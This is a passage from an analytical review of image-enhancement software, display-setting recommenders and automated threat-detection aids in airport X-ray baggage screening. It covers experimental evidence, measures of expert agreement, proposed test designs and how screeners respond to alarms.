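The rule completely separated five grey objects in an artificial picture. On a real scan containing a narrow wooden knife, it placed the four thresholds at 8, 21, 35 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, which left everything above 100 in a single band. Zheng concluded that the method works when an image's brightness values are not bunched in a narrow range. A rule based on equal numbers of points can easily split one object or group several together, because those divisions need not match the boundaries of objects.

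Zheng's test with the 40 screeners included a slice, which gave the best results. The screeners clicked on each threat, and a program compared the click with the threat's true position.

| Version of the grey image | Threats located |
|---|---|
| Raw scan | 51.5% |
| Negative | 72% |
| Local histogram equalisation, overlaid | 74.5% |
| Negative with small bright peaks isolated (h-domes) | 79.5% |
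| Histogram equalisation | 81% |
| Gamma correction | 82% |
| Logarithmic brightening | 83% |
| First cumulative slice, stretched | 83.5% |

These are large gains, and they came from working screeners. The screeners also rated the processed images 170% more helpful on average, so in this case their opinions agreed with their detection results. But four quite different methods scored between 81 and 83.5%, so most of the benefit probably came from making a very dim picture visible at all, which a modern scanner's colour image already does. Every test scan also contained a threat, so the experiment could not measure false alarms on harmless bags.

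The selected slice showed only the least dense parts of each bag. It suited glass and wooden knives but would leave out most of a steel gun. Picking one slice therefore means guessing what kind of threat to look for, and a screener who sees only that slice has no sign when the guess is wrong.

### Fading everything outside a flagged area

The US patent *User interface for use in security screening providing image enhancement capabilities* (number 8494210) describes a system in which an automated threat detector first marks an area that may contain a prohibited object. The software then fades everything outside that area, and can also emphasise or enlarge the area itself.

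This combines a display recommendation with a diagnostic aid. The screener does not need an alarm message to know that the sharp part of the image is the suspicious part, and the patent describes drawing attention to that part as the purpose. Another version adds a scale showing the estimated probability of a threat, which is explicit diagnostic advice.

If the detector flags nothing, the software has no area to keep sharp and presumably fades nothing. The danger arises when the detector flags the wrong object, such as nail scissors, and misses a block of explosive elsewhere in the bag. The software then fades the explosive, making it harder to see than it would be without the software. An ordinary alarm box around the scissors could also draw the screener's eye away from the explosive, but it would not fade the explosive.

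In the system the patent describes, the screener can switch between the altered image and the original scanner image, and can separately adjust how strongly the software fades the surroundings and emphasises the flagged area. The system can also keep thumbnails of earlier bags for the screener to reopen. These controls give a screener who doubts the software a quick way to check it, but the screener has to choose to use them.

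### Painting out harmless objects

*Benign Object Detection and Distractor Removal in 2D Baggage Scans* (Sebernegg, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at TU Wien, describes software that detects everyday objects such as keys, batteries and zips, rather than threats, and erases them so that the rest of the image is easier to search.

The argument for this approach is that harmless objects are easier to detect than threats. A threat detector must find every weapon, including concealed ones. A detector of harmless objects can miss half the keys it scans without endangering anyone, and passengers rarely try to hide their keys. However, it must not identify a dangerous object as harmless.

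Sebernegg trained a neural network to recognise eight kinds of harmless object and four kinds of weapon in greyscale images. The software outlined each harmless object it found and filled the outline with brightness values from the surroundings. The most successful version filled the outline from the edge inwards and then smoothed the result. Where a harmless object overlapped a weapon, the software left the overlap unchanged to avoid erasing the weapon.

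Sebernegg measured clutter with a quadtree, which splits an image into four blocks, splits any uneven block into four again, and continues until every block is nearly uniform. The final number of blocks is the clutter score. The best variant lowered this score in 128 of 130 images. An edge-based score like Munteanu and Rosa's would tend to worsen after the same change, since erasing an object erases its edges. Two automatic measures of image quality can thus give opposite results for the same image, and only a test with people, which Sebernegg did not run, could settle which is right.

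She used a model of visual attention that estimates how strongly each part of an image stands out. With the same variant, the erased areas stood out about 32% less than before. Removing clutter almost always made the picture simpler, but the weapons stood out more in only 54% of the images, and the average gain was just 0.9 points on a scale of 0 to 255.

The detector's errors matter more than these averages. It classified one of the 37 knives in the test images as a battery, so the software would have painted over the knife. It missed another 14 knives. If one of these lay under a battery, the software could paint over the overlap, because it leaves an overlap visible only when it has detected the weapon. The detector also reported 131 harmless objects where the images had no matching label. Sebernegg attributes some of these to repeated detections of the same object, but any others would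 have led the software to erase something it had not correctly identified.

Removing an object from the image can mislead the screener even when the software has identified it correctly. Sebernegg points out that the erased area looks empty, although the bag is not empty there. She also gives the example of a nail bomb, which becomes harder to recognise once the software has removed the nails. A rule that treats each object separately handles nails packed around an explosive the same way as a box of nails for a shelf.

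CT would avoid part of the problem, because the software could make a battery invisible in a three-dimensional scan without changing what lies in front of it or behind it. A flat image has no separate record of objects that overlap the battery. The software could also mark harmless objects and leave them in place. Sebernegg suggests highlighting laptops and other electronics that screeners often have to check by hand, which would use the same detector.

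### How much the software decides

How much control a screener keeps depends less on the algorithm than on how the machine presents its choice. The Exeter network outputs the name of an algorithm. A manufacturer could use that output to light up a button, set the opening view, or replace the image without telling anyone. The consequences would be quite different in each case, even with the same predictions and error rate.

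| Arrangement | What appears first | How the screener reaches the other view | Nearest published design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional suggestion | Original image, with a setting proposed | Accepts the suggestion | Singh and colleagues' prediction, if shown as a proposal |
| Preset that the screener can undo | Altered image | Switches back to the original | US patent 8494210 |
| View with no visible alternative | Altered image | Has no control for it | Woodell and colleagues' automatic processing |

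A hurried screener who ignores an optional suggestion misses only its possible benefit, but a preset applies the software's choice unless the screener changes it. The break-even calculation for altered images applies here because a bad preset does less damage the more often screeners switch back.

Abidi and colleagues made the choice more automatic when they replaced a series of slices with a single one. Screeners who had the series could notice that an object appeared in one slice but not in another. Sebernegg's images, which had objects erased from them, could fall under either of the last two arrangements, depending on whether a console offered the unedited version. The case for offering it is especially strong when software deletes objects, because screeners can't become suspicious of an object they never see.

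Woodell and colleagues proposed the most automatic approach. Their method, Retinex, adjusts each point of the image in relation to the points around it, which brings out detail in dark areas without washing out bright ones. Once engineers have found good settings for X-ray images in general, the processing needs no input from the user, and the researchers wanted it to be "transparent to the screener". Retinex applies one fixed method to every bag rather than choosing a setting for each, although its effect varies from point to point.

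The examples look impressive. In one, the processed image lets the viewer see through a coin that another technique turns into a featureless blot. Woodell and colleagues predicted faster and more reliable screening, but they supported this with pictures, not a test of screeners. Local contrast adjustment, the nearest setting that researchers have tested, slightly lowered bomb detection among hold baggage staff.

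Woodell and colleagues note that most X-ray systems already adjust brightness and contrast before anyone sees the image, so even the "original" image partly reflects the manufacturer's decisions. Sebernegg writes that explosive detection systems for cabin baggage can also mark suspicious areas, which is diagnostic advice. It is unconfirmed whether any scanner in service in 2025 or 2026 also picks a different display setting for each bag. The patent shows that someone wanted to protect such a design, but it isn't evidence that an airport has installed it.

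## Testing recommendations against experts who disagree

The Exeter network matched experts' choices much better than a single fixed enhancement algorithm did, though the abstract of *Image Enhancement Optimization for Hand-Luggage Screening at Airports* gives no percentages. This result shows that the 11 viewability measures contain some information about which algorithm an expert will choose, provided the fixed algorithm is the one experts choose most often. Otherwise, the network could beat it without having learned anything about individual bags. For example, if experts pick one algorithm for half of all images and the fixed algorithm for only 20%, a network that always recommends the first would score 50% against 20%.

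The score also depends on who the experts are and how often they agree. If the same people label the training and test images, the network may partly have learned their personal preferences, so a stricter test would use experts who did not label the training images. A match rate of 70% is poor if experts agree with each other on 95% of images, but about as good as can be expected if they agree on only 70%.

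### Why experts choose different settings

Experts can disagree for four quite different reasons, and a test can look for each of them.

| Source of disagreement | How to look for it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have different standards or tastes | Several experts judge the same images | Each expert is consistent, but they differ from one another |
| One expert is inconsistent | The expert judges the same images again, in a new order, after a week or so | The second choice often differs from the first |
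| Several settings are equally good | Experts may answer "no difference" | Choices switch between the same two or three settings |
| The best setting depends on the threat | Experts choose separately for guns, knives and bombs | Agreement rises once everyone is looking for the same thing |

When an expert gives different answers on different days, it can mean that several settings are equally good or that the expert is being careless. The pattern of the changes helps to show which. An expert who switches between the original image and a slightly lighter version has probably found two good views, but one who switches between the original, the negative and "metal only" may be guessing.

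The fourth source of disagreement, and the most awkward for a recommender, is that experts may be looking for different threats. An expert who is thinking of explosives may choose "metal removed" for a bag, while a colleague who is thinking of guns chooses "metal only" for the same bag. Both can be right, and each can make the same choice every time. Software that has to recommend one view for that bag will contradict at least one of them.

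In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) separated similar sources of variation in the inspection of welds. Five inspectors searched simulated X-ray images for 105 cracks. Each inspector searched the whole set twice, about a week apart and in a different order. The researchers knew where every crack was, so they recorded hits and misses rather than preferences. A test of display settings could still follow the same plan.

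In their model, an inspector finds a crack if it is at least as deep as a threshold Y, which varies from one inspection to the next:

Y = μ + τ + δ + γ + ε

Here μ is the average threshold, τ is the difficulty of the particular crack, δ is the inspector's general skill, γ is an inspector's special trouble with one crack, and ε is the change between one viewing and the next. The estimated standard deviations were 14.9 microns for τ, 4.1 for δ, 0.8 for γ and 2.1 for ε. When these are squared to give variances, differences between cracks made up about 91% of the total variance, differences between inspectors 7%, and changes between viewings 2%.

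The figure for inspectors is unreliable because it comes from only five people, two of them inexperienced. The data are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 1.6 to 16 microns. Choices between display settings would probably give a much larger γ than crack detection did, since experts who look for different threats would favour different views of the same bag.

The weld images also show that a picture may have no single best view. The detector recorded more brightness levels than the monitor could show, so someone had to decide which levels to display. A range that revealed a crack in the thick part of the weld hid a crack in the thin part, and vice versa. Xia and colleagues concluded that inspectors needed several views of each image.

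### Measuring agreement

Two experts will sometimes agree by luck, especially if both have a favourite setting. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, a researcher multiplies the two experts' rates of choosing each setting and adds up the results. If both experts choose the original image for 40% of bags and three other settings for 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If they actually agree on 60% of bags, then

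κ = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

The experts have achieved 43% of the agreement that was available beyond chance. The same formula works for one expert's first and second choices.

Kappa can be misleading when one setting is very popular. Suppose two experts each choose the original image for 80% of bags and a lighter version for 20%. They would agree on 68% of bags by chance alone. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is only 0.25, even though they agree more often than the pair in the first example. Kappa is low here mostly because there were few bags on which they were likely to disagree. It therefore helps to publish the raw agreement and the popularity of each setting alongside kappa.

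No published study appears to report kappa for experts choosing among display settings for baggage. Medical imaging gives some idea of how much agreement can vary. In *Towards order of magnitude X-ray dose reduction in breast cancer imaging* (2025), Pakzad, Turnbull and colleagues asked radiologists and other imaging specialists to rate three versions of breast scans: a low-dose scan, the same scan after software had removed noise, and a scan at six times the dose. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when the differences between ratings come almost entirely from the images and near 0 when raters agree no better than chance.

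| Quality that the specialists rated | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Noise | 0.94 |
| Overall image quality | 0.81 |
| Artefacts (false features) | 0.63 |
| Visibility of calcifications | 0.52 |
| Sharpness of tissue boundaries | −0.20 |
| Contrast | −0.41 |

Raters looking at the same scans agreed almost perfectly about noise but contradicted one another about contrast. Pakzad and colleagues suggest that noise can look like fine detail, which some raters may have mistaken for contrast. Measured contrast also hardly differed between the versions (0.17 in the low-dose scans and 0.15 in the others), so raters had little difference to detect.

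How much experts agree depends a great deal on what they are asked. If they are asked which view is best, each expert has to decide how much noise, sharpness and contrast matter, and for what purpose. Asking which view would make a knife easiest to find should produce more consistent answers, although they might still be wrong.

### Combining judgements that conflict

To score a recommendation, researchers usually need to combine several experts' choices into one reference judgement. The simplest way is a majority vote. If three experts each pick the better of two settings 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 78% of the time. But people who trained together may well make the same mistakes, in which case voting helps much less.

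A vote also discards the margin. A five-to-zero result counts the same as three to two, and with ten settings to choose from, the winner may have only two votes out of five. Voting can also exclude the views of a consistent minority. If four experts look for guns and one looks for bombs, the reference will describe the best view for finding guns.

Researchers can instead accept any setting that, say, at least two of five experts chose. The design by Singh and colleagues would suit this kind of scoring, since it could link one image to more than one algorithm. However, accepting several answers makes the test easier. With ten settings and three acceptable answers for every image, a random choice scores 30%, compared with 10% when only one answer is acceptable. The fixed baseline rises too, and a recommender could do well by always picking a setting that appears on most lists of acceptable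 settings. All the scores in a comparison must therefore use the same lists.

In a paired comparison, an expert sees one bag under two settings and says which view is better. A standard model gives each setting a score and predicts the choices from the difference. If settings A and B have scores a and b, the chance that an expert prefers A is

P(A over B) = e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

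Equal scores mean that experts split evenly between A and B, and a one-point lead for A means that they prefer A about 73% of the time. The scores also show near-ties, which a single vote would hide. If experts prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model fits badly, a sign that they are using more than one standard.

The main drawback of comparing settings in pairs is the time it takes. Ten settings make 45 pairs, so 100 images require 4,500 comparisons from each expert, or more than six hours at five seconds each. Narrowing the choice to four settings cuts this to 600 comparisons and 50 minutes, but whoever picks the four may leave out the best one. Comparisons also only rank settings against each other, so a setting can win every pair and still be a poor way to find a threat.

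The last common method gives more weight to reliable experts. Software can start from the majority vote, estimate how often each expert matches it, recount the votes using weights based on those estimates, and repeat until the results stop changing. For a choice between two settings, the ideal weight for an expert who is right with probability r is ln[r / (1 − r)], if the experts' mistakes are independent. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one expert of the first kind outvotes five of the second.

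Agreement alone is a weak basis for weighting experts' judgments, because it does not distinguish an unreliable expert from an unusual one. The only explosives specialist in a group may be given less weight for noticing what the others overlook, and experts who share a bad habit will look highly reliable. It would be safer to base the weights on how well each expert finds threats in bags with known contents.

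### How high a score can go

In a hypothetical test, six experts who sometimes disagree each choose a display setting for the same 100 images. The researchers leave out one expert, take the majority choice of the other five as the reference, and count how often the left-out expert matches it. They repeat this for each expert and average the results. They then score the software and the fixed setting against the same six sets of majority choices.

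The fixed setting matches the majority on 45 images, the left-out expert on 72, and the software on 68. Taken alone, 68 might seem mediocre. But the gap between the fixed setting and a typical expert is 27 points, and the software has closed 23 of them:

(68 − 45) / (72 − 45) = 23 / 27 = 0.85

The researchers leave each expert's own vote out of the majority used to score that expert, because including it would unfairly raise the expert's score. They also need a rule for ties, such as accepting either setting, and must apply it to all three competitors.

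The left-out expert's score is a useful benchmark, but software can exceed it. Suppose an expert who looks at one image many times would choose setting A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Two of the expert's own choices would match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Software that always predicted A would match 70% of the expert's choices. A recommender can therefore predict experts' choices better than another expert does simply by being more consistent, without using any more information about the bags.

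A test on 100 images also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose one left-out expert matches the majority on 14 images where the software doesn't, and the software matches it on 10 where the expert doesn't. The expert leads by four points, but the 95% margin of error is nearly ten points either way, so either could be better. If the software matches the majority on 33 images where the fixed setting doesn't, and the fixed setting matches it on 10 where the software doesn't, the software's 23-point lead has a margin of about 12 points. The software is clearly ahead, but its true lead could be anywhere from 11 to 35 points.

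Asking more experts about the same 100 images does little to help with this. Xia and colleagues warn that repeated judgements of one item are not independent, and that treating them as independent makes margins of error too narrow. Using a larger and more varied set of bags usually helps more.

The 32 mismatches also need a closer look. Some may be settings that experts would have found equally good, while others may fade a bomb to pale grey. A matching setting may also be one that everyone likes but that helps no one see better. A match rate of 68% therefore doesn't show whether the system meets the earlier requirement to choose well five-sixths of the time.

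### Preference and detection

Zheng's second airport test, of ways to add colour to grey scans, compared screeners' preferences with their success at finding threats. As in the first test, 40 working screeners looked for low-density threats, this time in the original grey scans and eight coloured versions. They rated each picture's helpfulness from 1 to 10, and afterwards they rated all nine versions of each scan side by side.

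Zheng found that screeners' ratings of the images broadly agreed with their detection rates. The grey original had the lowest rating and the lowest detection rate, with 31% of threats located, and a colour scheme called Springtime was highest on both, with 69.5% located. But screeners located only 60.5% of threats with CS1, one of the four best-rated schemes, and did better with two schemes they rated lower, Hot (65.5%) and Jet (62%).

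Someone who chose by rating would therefore have picked CS1 over Hot and might have missed about five more threats in every hundred, though chance could explain a gap that small. The test again had no harmless bags. Screeners also saw all the grey originals first, so some of the large improvement with colour may come from seeing the same bags again. Still, the screeners had just searched each picture for a threat when they rated it, so they had more to go on than experts who only look at a picture and say whether they like it.

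Xia and colleagues at first let each inspector control how the monitor displayed the weld images. The inspectors missed far more cracks than they did with a controlled display, so the researchers discarded those results and ran the test again. They give no figures for the early trials, and the inspectors were adjusting brightness over a continuous range, which is harder than pressing a button for a preset view. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the view a person selects works well.

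The breast scan ratings have a similar limit. Specialists judged the cleaned-up low-dose scans less noisy than scans at six times the dose, and about equal to them in overall quality. Pakzad and colleagues consider the improvement meaningful for diagnosis, but their results are ratings of appearance, not counts of tumours found.

### Perceived image quality

A formal rating procedure can make experts' opinions more consistent. Irvine, Young and colleagues (2015), in *Perceived X-ray image quality for baggage screening*, describe a protocol for basing a quality standard on human perception. It assesses the image as a security officer sees it on the display and lets researchers examine the effects of belt speed, scanner orientation, clutter and room lighting, so it is useful for comparing machines and workplaces. To use it to choose display settings, researchers would also need to show that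 people find more threats in the images they rate highly.

*Terahertz Security Image Quality Assessment by No-reference Model Observers* (Hu, Min and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a rating scale can determine the ratings it produces. Fifteen observers, only two of them experts, rated 181 terahertz scans, which reveal objects under a person's clothing. The five-point scale defined quality by how annoying the noise was. The researchers then tried to predict the average ratings with 13 published algorithms.

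The best algorithm's scores correlated at 0.89 with the ratings. Average image brightness did slightly better, at 0.90, apparently because observers took white points for noise. Scores from two sharpness algorithms also correlated strongly with the ratings, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, because the noisy images were the sharp ones. These correlations don't show whether a person could see a knife, and Hu and colleagues call for new rating criteria that also cover the part of the image where a prohibited object might be.

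A recommender trained on such ratings would learn to recommend dark, smooth pictures. Its recommendations could match the observers' ratings very closely, and its viewability measures would then look thoroughly validated.

Evidence from bomb disposal also supports quality measures. In *Study of Bomb Technician Threat Identification Performance on Degraded X-ray Images* (2021), more than 40 bomb technicians examined images of varying quality, and their success at identifying threats correlated strongly with image quality. In *Predicting Detection Performance on Security X-Ray Images*, Gupta, Sinno and colleagues (2019) developed ways to predict such performance from the image itself. They note that medical researchers had done similar work, but that little had been done on security X-rays.

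However, these studies concern degraded images. Blur and noise remove information from the whole image, so people predictably do worse. A display setting usually makes some things clearer and others fainter, which is hard to capture in a single quality score. A measure could always rank a sharp image above a blurred one and still be useless for choosing between "metal only" and "organic only".

Glover (2015), a researcher working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described a general trend towards image quality standards in which an algorithm, rather than a person, does the scoring. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Evaluating the Imaging Performance of Security X-Ray Systems* uses separate test objects for human perception and objective evaluation. An objective score does not depend on who is looking at the image, but it does not necessarily predict how many threats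 a screener will find.

A third approach still uses a human observer but sets a task with a right answer. TNO Human Factors in the Netherlands built a prototype tester, described in *Baxster*, in which the observer identifies which way a triangle is pointing. The developers compare it to an eye test and report that results are strongly related to the recognition of real objects. Nobody has to agree on what good quality means, because the observer either sees the direction or does not. But seeing a triangle on a test object is a different task from recognizing a pistol in a suitcase, and the test cannot show that a setting has hidden one class of material.

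### Scoring detection on bags with known contents

In the most direct test, screeners look for real threats in bags packed by researchers. The researchers can pack each bag twice, once with a threat and once with a harmless object in its place, and scan both versions. They know the right answer for every image, so they can count false alarms as well as hits. They can also compare the two scans to see whether the software changes its recommendation when a threat is present. If it does, the choice of view could itself give screeners a hint.

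Inserting a picture of a threat into an existing scan is cheaper, but it can distort a test of display settings. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 24% of such images contained artefacts, 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, and 34% had at least one of these faults. A setting that made the edge of an inserted picture more visible would raise the hit rate in the test without helping screeners find real threats at the checkpoint.

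Four conditions would separate the questions that a match rate runs together:

| What the screener sees | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| The original image | The baseline that a checkpoint already has |
| The setting that experts chose for the bag | Whether following the experts helps at all |
| The setting that the software recommends | Whether the software helps |
| A setting that the software recommended for a different bag | Whether it matters that the choice fits the bag |

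The original has to be the baseline because it did best in the largest comparison of settings. The last condition shuffles the software's recommended settings among the bags. If screeners do as well with the shuffled settings as with the recommended ones, the software's analysis of individual images has not helped them.

Each screener should see each bag only once, and different groups should see it under different conditions. This avoids the problem in Zheng's test, where screeners saw the coloured pictures after the originals. Screeners also need to practise with every setting first, or the test will partly measure their surprise at unfamiliar settings. When they call a bag suspect, they should click on the threat, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a find.

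Suppose 120 screeners each judge 100 threat bags and 100 harmless ones, split evenly among the four conditions. Each condition then has 3,000 judgements of threat bags. With hit rates near 80%, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about one percentage point if the judgements were independent. The real standard error would probably be larger because the same bags and screeners recur, and a pilot test could estimate how much larger. The analysis therefore needs separate terms for bags and screeners, like those in the weld study.

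The test should concentrate on bags for which the software changes the original image. If it changes 40% of images and raises the hit rate on those by four points, the gain across all bags is only 1.6 points, which is much harder to detect. The researchers should also report results separately for guns, knives and bombs, because a setting that helps screeners find ten more knives but makes them miss ten more bombs has an average effect of zero.

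The researchers should also record inspection times and report d<sub>a</sub> alongside the hit and false alarm rates. If screeners could switch views, the researchers would need to test reliance on the recommendations separately.

No published experiment appears to have tested a display recommender in this way. The condition that uses the experts' settings would be worth running first, before anyone trains a network. If screeners find no more threats with those settings than with the original image, software that matched the experts on every bag would not improve detection either.

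## How screeners respond to automated advice

Screeners spend very little time changing the display. Swann, Popovic and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Interactions and the Design of the Airport Passenger Screening Process*, observed nine officers at an Australian international airport, each for a 20-minute turn at the X-ray machine. The officers wore eye-tracking glasses and described aloud what they were doing. They spent 33% of the turn searching images, 27% examining particular items, and 1%, or about 12 seconds, applying image enhancement functions.

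That figure probably covers only the time spent operating the controls, since looking at the altered image would count as searching or examining. If each press took a second, an officer made about a dozen presses in a turn. Meuter and Lacherez measured a rate of 5.4 images a minute at another airport. At that rate, a turn covers just over 100 images, so officers would have left the view unchanged for most bags. A sample of nine officers is too small to be conclusive, and people may work differently when they have to explain themselves.

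The officers changed the view to identify an item that had caught their attention, or to cope with a difficult image such as a cluttered one. In the first case, the officers were already suspicious when they changed the view, whereas software that sets the opening view changes the picture before the screener has found anything suspicious.

Officers also handled doubts by sending the bag through the machine again, asking for a manual search or talking to a colleague. They spent up to 13% of the turn dealing with bags, staff and passengers instead of processing images, far longer than they spent on the display functions. If a well-chosen view settled even a few of these doubts, it would save much more time that way than by replacing button presses.

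### How experience changes the use of display settings

*Airport Security Screeners Expertise and Implications for Interface Design* (Swann, Popovic and colleagues, 2014) compared novice and expert screeners using eye tracking, spoken commentary and interviews. Neither group had much difficulty with routine images. When an image was out of the ordinary, experts used the display functions in structured sequences, while novices worked by trial and error.

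The later field study of 39 Australian screeners suggests that experts also need such help less often. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2024) reports that more experienced screeners could more often decide without any problem solving, such as changing the view. Less experienced screeners tended to keep searching or to leave the decision to someone else. Beginners took about six months on the job to solve problems at a similar level to experienced screeners.

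*Airport Security Screener Problem-Solving Knowledge and Implications* (2019) found that, among 40 screeners at an Australian airport, those who lacked the relevant knowledge sought assistance and deferred their decisions. Display recommendations might therefore help beginners most, although beginners are also the least able to notice a bad one.

No published study appears to count how often working screeners press each button, or in what order. The training records that Michel and colleagues planned to examine could provide some of this data. Without published counts, we can't tell whether a recommender would mostly repeat what experts already do or direct them to views they rarely use.

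### A diagnostic aid tested on screeners and students

The experiments on automated advice in baggage screening tested diagnostic aids, not display recommendations. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students, after excluding one student who performed very poorly. Participants had up to 20 seconds to search each of 265 greyscale images for a gun or knife. Half of the images contained one. To reject a bag, participants had to click on the suspicious item.

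Half of each group had an aid that they could switch between three levels at any time. The lowest level showed nothing, the middle level put a red frame around the whole bag with the word "Target", and the highest level put the frame around the suspicious object. At the two higher levels, the aid displayed "No target" when it detected nothing. It was right on 75% of images. It raised an alarm for every bag that contained a threat, but it also raised false alarms for some harmless bags and sometimes framed a harmless object when the weapon was elsewhere, an error called a miscue.

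The hit and false alarm rates below are approximate, worked back from each group's average d′ and c.

| Group | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Threats marked in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the aid | 2.29 | 0.43 | 76% | 6% | 74% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 84% | 9% | 78% |
| Students without the aid | 1.15 | 0.63 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 67% | 15% | 57% |

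Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that the aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners'. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the test of whether the two groups benefited differently narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The students clearly improved, but even with the aid they performed far worse than screeners without it.

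With the aid, screeners' criterion fell, so they rejected bags more readily. They caught more threats but also raised more false alarms. (The paper's discussion describes a shift towards fewer rejections, but its table of scores shows the opposite.) Screeners clicked in the right place for only about half of the extra hits. In the rest, they rejected a dangerous bag while pointing at something harmless. A manual search might still find the weapon that the screener had not seen.

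Sterchi and colleagues found that d′ falls when screeners merely become more willing to reject bags, so an unchanged d′ during such a shift may also understate the benefit. With the ratio of 0.5 from their experiment, the screeners' d<sub>a</sub> rises from about 1.90 to 2.10. That ratio comes from different images and different people, so the calculation is a reason to doubt the "no benefit" conclusion, not a corrected result.

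### Agreement with an aid is not the same as influence

Screeners rejected 76% of the bags that the aid flagged, compared with 58% for students. Screeners also passed 96% of the bags that it marked "No target", compared with 88% for students. Chavaillaz and colleagues call the first percentage compliance and the second reliance. "Reliance" can also have a broader meaning that covers any influence of the advice on an inspection. The researchers had expected students to follow the aid more than screeners did. They suggest that screeners followed it more because they could better judge its accuracy.

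There is a simpler explanation. A screener who ignored the aid completely would still agree with it often, because both would spot many of the same guns. Suppose that half of the aid's errors were false alarms and half were miscues. For every 100 images, it would then flag the 50 with a threat and 12.5 of the harmless ones. Screeners with the unaided hit and false alarm rates in the table would reject

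(0.76 × 50 + 0.06 × 12.5) / 62.5 = 62%

of the flagged bags without paying the aid any attention. Students would reject about 41%. The aid therefore seems to have raised agreement with alarms by roughly 14 percentage points among screeners and 17 among students. The gap between the two groups needs no explanation beyond the screeners' greater skill at spotting weapons, which their training would be expected to give them. Similarly, students would have passed about 89% of the unflagged bags on their own, and they passed 88% with the aid.

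Three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid never switched it on, and the compliance figures exclude them. Each image opened at the level of advice used for the previous one, and the other 12 screeners rarely changed that level once they had set it. On average, the 15 screeners changed it about once in eight images and students about once in three, although this difference could be due to chance. People might also leave a preset display alone, but choosing how much advice to receive is a different decision from choosing how to look at a bag.

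### When it makes sense to overrule an alarm

A sensible response to an alarm depends on how common threats are as well as on how accurate the aid is. Suppose that 2% of bags contain a threat, and that the aid has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.15. Out of 1,000 bags:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

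Of the 165 alarms, 18 are for real threats, or about 11%. Of the 835 cases without an alarm, 2 are threats, or about 0.2%. An alarm makes a threat more than five times as likely as it was before, but 147 of the 165 alarms (89%) are false, and a screener who never made a mistake would overrule those 147.

Whether to overrule a particular alarm also depends on what the screener sees in the image and on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a threat is k times as bad as searching a harmless bag, it pays to reject whenever the probability of a threat exceeds

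1 / (1 + k)

With k = 5, the threshold is about 17%, so an alarm alone isn't enough to justify a search. With k = 100, it is about 1%, and the screener should reject every flagged bag unless the image gives a good reason not to. The odds of a threat after the alarm are 18 to 147, and they have to fall to 1 to 100 before the screener clears the bag. That requires an image at least 12 times as typical of a harmless bag as of a dangerous one. A flagged block that is recognisably cheese might be enough, but a block the screener merely thinks is probably food would not.

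Screeners also need to be careful when the aid raises no alarm. The 0.2% figure covers only the threats that the aid is designed to detect, so the lack of an alarm from an explosives detector gives screeners almost no information about whether a bag contains a knife.

### Explosives alarms that screeners dismiss

Working screeners do overrule many alarms. In an experiment described in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. A simulated aid drew red frames around possible explosives. The researchers compared three versions of it:

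| Simulated aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Like the first, but active for one bag in four | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted an aid's alarms more often when a larger share of those alarms were correct, a measure called the positive predictive value. The 86% aid and the 21% aid differed greatly in how many explosives they found, but their alarms were equally likely to be correct, and screeners accepted them at nearly the same rate.

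CASRA interprets this as a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms start to ignore real ones. The match between the last two columns is weak evidence for that by itself. A perfect screener using the 86% aid would accept only the 30% of its alarms that were correct. Someone who accepted 30% at random would have the same compliance score but would miss most of the explosives.

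Better evidence comes from screeners with the 86% aid, who dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, so they and the aid together found fewer explosives than the aid had flagged. By contrast, screeners found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, far more than the two weaker aids flagged, and were more confident in their answers. They also accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. Their false alarm rate was about the same with all three aids, although one aid raised four times as many false alarms as the others.

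Alarms would be even less likely to be correct at a checkpoint than in the experiment, because explosives are rarer there. The figures in the table imply that roughly 9% of the test images contained explosives. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% of images at checkpoints do, and nearly all of those explosives are simulated ones from tests and image projection. At a rate of 2%, only about 8% of the first aid's alarms would be correct. With the same hit rate of 86% but a false alarm rate of 5%, which newer CT machines may achieve, only about a quarter of alarms would be correct.

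### Marking a place or only warning

A direct cue marks where the aid has detected something, while an indirect cue indicates only that the bag may contain a threat. Direct cues reduce searching when they are correct, but can draw the search away from the real threat when they are wrong. Chavaillaz and colleagues offered both kinds of cue but let people choose between them, so their results cannot show which works better.

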